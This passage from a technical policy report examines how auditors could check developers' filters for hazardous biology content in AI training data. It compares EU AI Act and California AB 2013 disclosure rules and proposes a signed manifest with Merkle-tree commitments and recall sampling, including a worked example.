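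The overall scores are less reliable than those for individual sections. Blankvoort and colleagues describe each overall score as the average of the section scores. However, the five usefulness scores for SmolLM3-3B average 69.8%, but the reported overall score is 86.0%. The other overall scores do not match simple averages either.

Bielik also shows that a complete summary can leave most of a model's history undocumented. Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and the Commission's template requires a company that modifies another's model to cover only the data used for the modification. An auditor would need Mistral's documentation to learn about any filtering of the original pretraining corpus, and the researchers had found no summary from Mistral.

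### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to publish a summary took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Since then, the Office has been able to check summaries, require corrections and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's notice, the Office can verify whether a developer has completed the template correctly, but it will not check whether a model was trained on specific works. Because the Office reviews only the document, an auditor should not treat a summary that passes as independently verified.

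Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released in the EU before August 2025. If they cannot recover some of the information despite their best efforts, they must state and justify the gaps.

Outsiders may learn little by requesting the confidential documentation. The AI Act requires the AI Office and national authorities to protect trade secrets in the records they receive, so a developer could give the Office a detailed account of its filter that no independent auditor sees.

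### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data on their websites. It covers systems released or substantially modified since January 2022, including many for which the EU's deadline is August 2027. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* gives the law's later amended text, which lists 12 items the documentation must include.

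The ninth item requires developers to state "[w]hether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets" and its purpose. This is broader than the EU's section on illegal content, because removing lawful virology papers also modifies a dataset. But developers do not have to describe their method, so one could probably comply by writing "Yes, we filtered the data to improve quality and safety".

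Developers must also disclose the period in which they collected the data and the dates they first used the datasets, which could help an auditor ask better questions. If they reveal when they built the hazard filter, an auditor can see whether some of the data is newer than the filter, as is probably the case for the gpt-oss models.

The 12 items form part of a "high-level summary of the datasets". According to the US law firm ECJ, this phrase replaced a stricter requirement for a "description of each dataset". The firm thinks a single summary of all the datasets arguably conflicts with the law's text and purpose. Such a summary would also make it impossible to establish which datasets a filter covered, because "we filtered the data" could refer to all of them or just one. *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring,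 points out that the law does not define "high-level" and has no provision on trade secrets.

### The first disclosures and the xAI lawsuit

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* states that the company uses publicly available data, data from partners, synthetic data, and information from users, trainers and researchers. It states that the datasets total trillions of tokens. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes it as a short summary that touches on all 12 items, and Anthropic's as more structured, with an explanation for each item.

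Neither company names specific datasets, so an auditor could not tell from either disclosure which datasets a filter had covered, however well the company described the filter. Goodwin expects other developers to base their disclosures on these two.

The status of a disclosure can also be unclear. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that the title of Anthropic's PDF begins with "[DRAFT]", so an auditor should ask whether the company has approved a final version. The post also claims that an AI wrote the document, but this rests largely on detection software, which is weak evidence. OpenAI's page says how many days ago it was last updated instead of giving a date, so an auditor should save a dated copy.

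In a separate, voluntary description of its data practices, OpenAI (2025) writes that it excludes websites known for "spam, illegal content, or harmful material". This is more specific than the ninth item requires, since it indicates that the company removes whole websites at that step. But the description does not define "harmful", and a rule that blocks disreputable websites would probably leave virology journals in the corpus.

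xAI has challenged AB 2013 in federal court. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, it had also declined to sign the transparency chapter of the EU's Code. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of AB 2013 while the case continues, in a ruling that PPC Land (2026) dates to 4 March 2026. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law is constitutional.

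xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. California's Attorney General argued that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it requires facts that help consumers choose between models, as reported in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of greater transparency, which it describes in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The appeals court heard the case on 18 November, but had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

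### The forms and the five audit questions

The table shows the most that each document requires about a hazard filter for lawful biology. Developers can always add more.

| Audit question | EU Model Documentation Form | EU public summary | California disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A general description of the processing | Nothing specific to lawful content | Whether the developer modified the data, and why |
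| Scope | The types of source and main characteristics of the data | Large public datasets and top web domains, without the filter used on each | Sources or owners, in summary |
| Execution | The rounded size of the final data | A very broad size range | The number of data points, possibly as a range |
| Effect | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Link | The model's name and, where available, its hash | The model's name and version | The date of first use of the datasets |

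The form is the best of the three on specification, and the public summary is often the best on scope. None requires a measurement of what a filter missed, so a developer could complete all three accurately and still give an auditor almost no way to tell Filter A from Filter B.

### Costly statements and testable statements

An auditor has some reason to trust a specific statement in a legal disclosure more than the same statement in a blog post, because a legal duty can make a developer more careful about what it writes. The EU requires the summary to be accurate and can fine a developer for a bad one. California's law has no enforcement provision of its own, but Jones Walker explains that the state can enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

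The effect depends on whether anyone could prove the statement false:

expected penalty = probability that someone proves the statement false × size of the penalty

Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion faces the maximum EU fine of €300 million for a false statement. If it falsely reports removing 2 million documents, and there is a 10% chance that someone will check the logs, the expected penalty is €30 million. If it instead writes "we take steps to reduce harmful content", the chance of a fine might be 0.1%, because almost any filter would make that statement true, and the expected penalty falls to €300,000.

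Doubling the fine would double both amounts, so the precise statement would still carry 100 times the risk. An honest developer faces a similar incentive, because an engineer might have miscounted the documents. A cautious lawyer might then delete the figure, even though it is the part an auditor could test.

The AI Act can discourage vagueness by requiring a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, and the AI Office can demand corrections to one that falls short. But the Office would probably judge the summary against its own template, which does not require developers to describe a filter that removes lawful biology content. To get a testable account of such a filter, the Office would have to use its power to request more information, and an independent auditor would have to negotiate access with the developer.

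## Fields for an audit-grade manifest

An auditor negotiating access to a developer's records has to ask for something specific. A good choice is a manifest, a structured, checkable record of a dataset's files, sources and processing steps. No standards body has adopted the 15-field manifest proposed below, but developers could take several of its fields from existing formats.

### Existing standards to build on

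Croissant already has places for source datasets, file hashes and the number of retained documents. Two other standards partly overlap with it.

SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is an open standard for bills of materials, which list a product's components. Version 3.0.1 describes software, AI models and datasets, and records their creators, provenance and integrity (SPDX, 2024). It can describe a single file or part of one, so it suits recording exactly which code and blocklist a filter used.

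The *Dataset* section of the SPDX standard covers how datasets are prepared, their characteristics and how they are accessed. Its two conformance rules require each dataset to have exactly one declared licence and exactly one concluded licence, so a developer could follow both without mentioning a filter. The pairing is still worth copying because it separates a stated fact from somebody's conclusion about it. A manifest could similarly put the auditor's estimate of the filter's recall next to the developer's.

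SPDX is still changing. In January 2026, it announced a test version of 3.1 and warned that some features might be dropped (SPDX, 2026). *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists the dataset section among the updated parts and describes a tool that compares metadata from sources such as Hugging Face and GitHub and flags conflicts. A similar tool could catch cases where a model card and a paper describe a filter differently.

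*Data Provenance Standards* (2023), from an industry group called the Data & Trust Alliance, proposed metadata to help companies choose which data to obtain and use. The metadata covers a dataset's source, legal rights, privacy, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and lineage, and includes a unique metadata identifier for each dataset. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from an outsider's demonstration of the standards, counts 22 fields in version 1.0.0, six of them on how the data was created.

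OASIS, a standards organisation, is developing a formal specification. OASIS (2026) released a draft dated 7 May 2026 for public review, so the fields may change. According to OASIS's *Call for Participation*, the committee aims for consistent tagging "down to database, table, and column levels". These levels are too coarse for a hazard filter, which removes rows. In a table of web pages, for example, the columns might be text, address and date, while the filter would remove individual pages.

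In the tables that follow, "New" means that none of the three standards clearly provides the field.

### The rule and the data it covered

| Field and content | Type | Auditor's check | Failure it answers | Existing source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sources**: each source dataset and its snapshot date | Names, dates, hashes | Look up sample documents in the named snapshots | "Trained on the Pile" can refer to different data | All three |
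| **Exempted data**: whatever skipped the filter, and why | List with counts | Run the filter on a sample of it | A filter for web pages can pass for a filter for everything | New |
| **Filter components**: code, settings, blocklist, classifier | File hashes | Hash the files and run them on a sample | *Deep Ignorance* describes its blocklist rule in two ways | Croissant (optional), SPDX |
| **Thresholds**: number of listed terms, classifier score, unit of removal | Numbers, fixed terms | Compare with the code and with retained documents' scores | The FineWeb card names its filters without their cutoffs | New |
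| **Order of steps**: every processing step, including other filters | Numbered list | Match each step's output to the next step's input | BookCorpus's creators left out some cleaning steps | Croissant, in part |

A developer should list exemptions even when they are sensible. A classifier for prose may work badly on computer code, for example, so the developer might exempt code from it. An auditor who does not know this will assume that the filter covered the code.

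Hashes identify the filter's components better than names do, since "biology classifier v2" could refer to several files. A developer can also record the hash of a blocklist without showing anyone the list. If the developer later gives an auditor a different list, the hash will not match.

The order of the steps affects what the counts mean. If a corpus contains ten copies of a hazardous page, the hazard filter removes ten documents when it runs before deduplication and one when it runs after.

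### What the filter did

| Field and content | Type | Auditor's check | Failure it answers | Existing source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Counts**: documents and tokens in, removed and kept at each step | Whole numbers | Add them up and recount some files | LAION's reported removals explain only part of LAION-5B's shrinkage | Croissant (final count) |
| **Retained set** | File hashes, Merkle root | Recompute the hashes | One version number can cover changing data | Croissant (optional) and SPDX for file hashes |
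| **Removed set** | Merkle root | Open a random sample | LAION-5B's creators kept no raw data to check | New |
| **Manual overrides**: documents that people restored or removed by hand | List with reasons and approvers | Read the overrides | Nobody recorded why some BookCorpus files are empty | New |
| **Later changes**: additions and deletions after filtering | Dated list with counts and new hashes | Run the filter on the additions | A corpus can grow after its filter has run | Croissant (version and date) |

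Developers should count tokens as well as documents because the two can give very different impressions, as they did for C4's word list.

Without the list of overrides, an auditor who reran the filter would get a slightly different set of removed documents and could not tell whether the difference was an error. The list can also reveal pressure to keep documents that the filter removed. If staff restored thousands of documents from one valuable source, the auditor should ask who approved it and why.

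MLCommons's Croissant has a true/false field for datasets whose contents keep changing. If it is set to true, an auditor should look closely at the list of later changes.

### Merkle trees

Several of the fields contain a Merkle root, a single hash that commits the developer to a large number of documents. To compute it, software hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. With four documents, where H is the hash function, the steps are:

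h₁ = H(document 1), and likewise h₂, h₃ and h₄

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

To prove that document 3 is in the tree, the developer gives the auditor the document and the hashes h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the document to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the result equals the root, the document is the one the developer committed to. Changing one character of the document would produce a different result.

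The proof needs only about log₂(n) hashes for n documents (*Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, 2026), so even for 998 million documents it takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-256.

An auditor can use the tree to test a sample without taking a copy of the corpus. The developer signs the root and the number of documents. The auditor then picks positions at random, and the developer supplies the documents at those positions with their proofs. The developer cannot swap an embarrassing document for a harmless one, because the harmless one would not lead to the signed root. The developer must sign first, because if it knew the positions in advance, it could prepare the documents there. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training, uses the same safeguard. It requires the roots of the dataset and the initial model to be fixed before training, and the auditors' random choice decides only which parts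 of the training they check.

Each entry in the tree can contain more than a document. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds the source, the licence and a hash of the preprocessing. For a hazard filter, the developer could add the number of blocklist terms found, the classifier's score and the decision to keep or remove the document. The auditor could then test the filter's execution without a full rerun by running it on each sampled document and comparing the scores.

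The developer should also put a secret random number in each entry, so that nobody can identify removed web pages by hashing public ones.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its hashes establish a record's integrity but do not prove that the computation behind it was correct. An auditor who samples documents from a Merkle tree also cannot draw any that the developer left out of it. If the developer left 10 million unfiltered documents out of the retained set's tree, every proof for the documents in the tree would still verify.

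### What the filter missed

| Field and content | Type | Auditor's check | Failure it answers | Existing source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation set**: where the test documents came from and how the developer chose them | Fixed terms ("random", "by score", "synthetic"), counts, Merkle proofs | Draw a new sample in the same way | Part of the *Deep Ignorance* recall test used web pages that the blocklist had already flagged | New |
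| **Labelling rules**: definition of "hazardous", number of readers, their rate of agreement | Text, numbers | Label some documents again without seeing the first labels | Annotators in *CroissantMiner* often disagreed about preprocessing | New |
| **Recall and precision**, with intervals | Numbers, with the counts behind them | Recalculate them | The EU and California forms require no measurement of misses | New |

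An interval shows how far a result could differ from the truth because of chance in the sample. Suppose the developer reads 2,000 randomly chosen removed documents and finds that 95 are hazardous:

precision = 95 / 2,000 = 4.75%

95% interval = 4.75% ± 1.96 × √(0.0475 × 0.9525 / 2,000) ≈ 3.8% to 5.7%

The filter therefore removed between about 76,000 and 114,000 hazardous documents.

The retained set is much harder to measure because hazardous documents are so rare in it. Suppose an auditor reads 600,000 randomly chosen retained documents and finds no hazardous ones. If p is the share that are hazardous, the chance of finding none in n documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can be 95% confident that p is below the value that makes this chance 5%:

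(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n = 3 / 600,000 = 5 per million

This shortcut is called the rule of three. In a set of 998 million documents, 5 per million is about 5,000 documents, as many as Filter A missed in the earlier example. At one minute per document, the auditor would spend 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, and still be unable to rule out 5,000 hazardous documents. To show that a filter that had caught 95,000 hazardous documents had a recall of at least 99%, the auditor would have to read about 3.1 million documents without finding a hazardous one.

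These figures hold only if the readers recognise every hazardous document. If they recognised only 80%, the bound from 600,000 documents would rise to 6.25 per million.

Auditors can find missed documents much faster by sampling according to the classifier's score. Suppose Filter A's 5,000 missed documents are distributed as follows:

| Retained documents | Number | Hazardous | Documents to read per hazardous one found |
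|---|---|---|---|
| Score just below the threshold | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 333 |
| Lower score | 77,000,000 | 1,000 | 77,000 |
| No score, because they skipped the classifier | 920,000,000 | 1,000 | 920,000 |

A random sample of 600,000 documents would contain three hazardous ones on average. A sample of 10,000 from just below the threshold would contain about 30, from which the auditor could estimate that this group held 2,000 to 4,300 hazardous documents. The developer could then decide whether to lower the threshold. Removing the whole group would raise recall from 95% to 98% and discard 0.1% of the corpus.

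However, sampling near the threshold can find only documents that the classifier almost caught. A protocol in unusual wording might contain no blocklist terms and so never receive a score. The auditor therefore needs the random sample too. The auditor could also run a different classifier on some of the 920 million unscored documents and read the ones it ranks highest.

### The model and the signer

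| Field and content | Type | Auditor's check | Failure it answers | Existing source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training-run identifier**: the run, the model version and the Merkle root of the data it read | Identifiers, hash | Compare with the training system's logs | Anthropic's post on its filtering experiment names no released model | New, though SPDX covers both models and datasets |
| **Signer and date** | Name, role, date, digital signature | Verify the signature | Anyone can edit a count in a Croissant file without leaving a trace | Croissant and SPDX for the creator; signature new |

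A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved the exact contents of a file, and any later edit invalidates the signature. It does not show that the entries are true, so the signer should be someone with authority over the filtering who can be held responsible for a false entry.

A manifest can be complete, signed and consistent and still describe data the developer did not train the model on. Suppose an engineer starts the training job with the path to an older, unfiltered copy, and someone then copies the Merkle root from the filter's records into the training-run field. The counts will add up and every sampled document will match. The root in that field should therefore come from the training system's own log, which the auditor still has to trust.

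Researchers are working on stronger evidence. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the idea of a "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider which data produced a model. One of their methods relies on a model's tendency to temporarily fit recently seen data unusually well. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) object that such tests are poor at detecting additional, undeclared data. This is a serious weakness in a filtering audit, because a developer could train on some of the removed documents as well as the whole retained set.

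Liu and Sharma propose a signed record of the training run that the trainer can add to but not alter. For each training step, software records hashes of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after. It also replays randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. In a simplified version, if the software replays 1% of the steps and 300 steps used undeclared data, the chance of missing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If only one step used undeclared data, the chance of missing it is 99%.

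An outsider can use the finished record to check whether a particular document was in the training data. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory, which many developers would probably accept. But the largest commercial models are much bigger, and the practical version depends on the trainer being unable to forge or modify deliberately obscured software. To catch a developer that falsely claims to have withheld a document, the outsider also needs access to the model and its training data.

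### A filled-in manifest

Here is a small manifest for the billion-document corpus and Filter A. A real one would list every source, file and processing step.

```json
{
  "sources": [
    { "id": "web", "snapshot": "2026-01-31", "documents": 900000000 },
    { "id": "papers", "snapshot": "2025-12-15", "documents": 50000000 },
    { "id": "code", "snapshot": "2025-12-20", "documents": 50000000 }
  ],
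  "exempted": [
    { "source": "code", "reason": "classifier not suited to code" }
  ],
  "components": {
    "program": "<hash>", "blocklist": "<hash>", "classifier": "<hash>"
  },
  "thresholds": {
    "minimumListedTerms": 2, "removeAtScore": 0.5, "unit": "document"
  },
  "steps": [
    { "order": 1, "name": "blocklist", "in": 950000000,
      "kept": 870000000, "sentToNextStep": 80000000 },
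    { "order": 2, "name": "classifier", "in": 80000000,
      "kept": 77999500, "removed": 2000500 }
  ],
  "overrides": { "restored": 800, "removed": 300, "log": "<hash>" },
  "retained": { "documents": 998000000, "tokens": 995000000000,
                "root": "<root 1>" },
  "removed": { "documents": 2000000, "tokens": 5000000000,
               "root": "<root 2>" },
  "laterChanges": [
    { "date": "2026-03-20", "deleted": 40000, "added": 40000,
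      "filterApplied": true, "newRetainedRoot": "<root 3>" }
  ],
  "evaluation": {
    "labellingRules": "<hash>", "readersPerDocument": 2,
    "removedSample": { "method": "random", "read": 2000, "hazardous": 95 },
    "retainedSample": { "method": "random", "read": 600000, "hazardous": 3 },
    "nearThresholdSample": { "method": "by score", "read": 10000,
                             "hazardous": 30 },
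    "precision": { "estimate": 0.0475, "low": 0.038, "high": 0.057 },
    "recall": { "estimate": 0.95, "low": 0.84, "high": 0.99 }
  },
  "trainingRun": { "id": "run-0147", "model": "example-model-1",
                   "dataRoot": "<root 3>" },
  "signed": { "name": "<name>", "role": "Head of data",
              "date": "2026-06-01", "signature": "<signature>" }
}
```

The auditor starts by reconciling the counts. The classifier removed 2,000,500 documents, staff restored 800 of them, and staff also removed 300 that the classifier had kept:

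removed = 2,000,500 − 800 + 300 = 2,000,000

retained = 50,000,000 + 870,000,000 + 77,999,500 + 800 − 300 = 998,000,000

The tokens should add up too. The shortened manifest has only the final token totals, but the full version would break them down like this:

| Where the documents went | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt code | 50,000,000 | 60 billion |
| Kept by the blocklist step | 870,000,000 | 780 billion |
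| Kept after the classifier and overrides | 78,000,000 | 155 billion |
| **Retained** | **998,000,000** | **995 billion** |
| **Removed** | **2,000,000** | **5 billion** |
| **Total** | **1,000,000,000** | **1,000 billion** |

On 20 March the developer replaced 40,000 documents with the same number of new ones. The total stayed at 998 million, so the counts would not show the replacement, but the Merkle root changed. The training run has the new root, as it should. The old root would mean the model was trained on the corpus as it was before 20 March.

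The recall estimate combines the two random samples. Three hazardous documents in 600,000 suggest that about 5,000 remain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,000 to 14,600:

recall = 95,000 / (95,000 + 5,000) = 95%

low end = 76,000 / (76,000 + 14,600) ≈ 84%

high end = 114,000 / (114,000 + 1,000) ≈ 99%

Because this calculation uses the ends of two 95% intervals, the auditor can be only about 90% confident in the range. Adding the sample from near the threshold would narrow the range only slightly, since most of the uncertainty comes from the other 997 million documents.

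Even this wide range is enough to tell Filter A from Filter B. Sampling Filter B's output in the same way would find about 50 hazardous documents among those removed and 30 among those retained, which gives a recall of 50% and a range of about 34% to 65%.

### Public, auditor-only and sealed fields

Developers could reasonably object to handing over all of this. Most of their objections are weaker if different people see different fields.

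| Level | Who sees it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Shares of documents and tokens removed; recall and precision with intervals and sample sizes; kinds of data exempted; Merkle roots; training-run identifier; signer and date |
| Auditor-only | Named auditors, under a confidentiality agreement | Source names and dates; exact counts; code; thresholds; order of steps; logs of overrides and later changes |
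| Sealed | Nobody outside by default; auditors inspect samples on the developer's premises | Blocklist; classifier; detailed labelling rules; retained and removed documents |

For a sealed item, the manifest contains only a hash or a Merkle root. This keeps the item secret but prevents the developer from changing it unnoticed before an inspection.

Sealing matters most for the removed documents, because a list of them would be a guide to hazardous material. The public root reveals none of their contents. But an auditor who reads 2,000 of the removed documents will see about 95 hazardous ones, so the developer and the auditor must agree on vetted readers with the right expertise. The developer also has to protect the removed set against theft. It could delete the set after the audit, but then later auditors couldn't check the first auditor's work.

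Trade secrets justify keeping source names and the exact corpus size out of the public fields, but they don't justify hiding the filter's recall. The public would have to trust the auditor about the confidential entries, so the auditor should publish a list of the checks it made.

Some developers may not want even an auditor to see their data. Zero-knowledge proofs could let them prove statements about the data without revealing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its dataset and model and proves that it trained the model on that dataset. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation, such as the number of training documents that a blocklist flags. But the survey notes that proving training is far harder than proving a finished model's output, and Liu and Sharma consider such methods usually too slow to be practical. For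 now, an inspection on the developer's premises is more realistic.

The cost objection is strongest for the labelling. The other records take little extra work because the filter already has to read every document and can count and hash them as it goes. SHA-256 hashes for a billion documents take 32 GB, and the 5 billion removed tokens would need about 20 GB as plain text. Some companies also keep parts of the record for their own purposes. IBM, which helped create the Data Provenance Standards, already documented lineage in its internal data reviews and tested whether the standards could speed them up.

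Reading 600,000 documents at $50 an hour would cost $500,000, or twice that with two readers per document. A large developer could afford this for a major model, but many smaller ones could not. They could instead read 60,000 documents for a tenth of the cost. If they found no hazardous ones, they could report a bound of 50 per million, which is just enough to cast doubt on a filter as weak as Filter B. A language model could also read the documents first and pass the suspicious ones to people, but the developer would then have to measure how many hazardous documents it missed.
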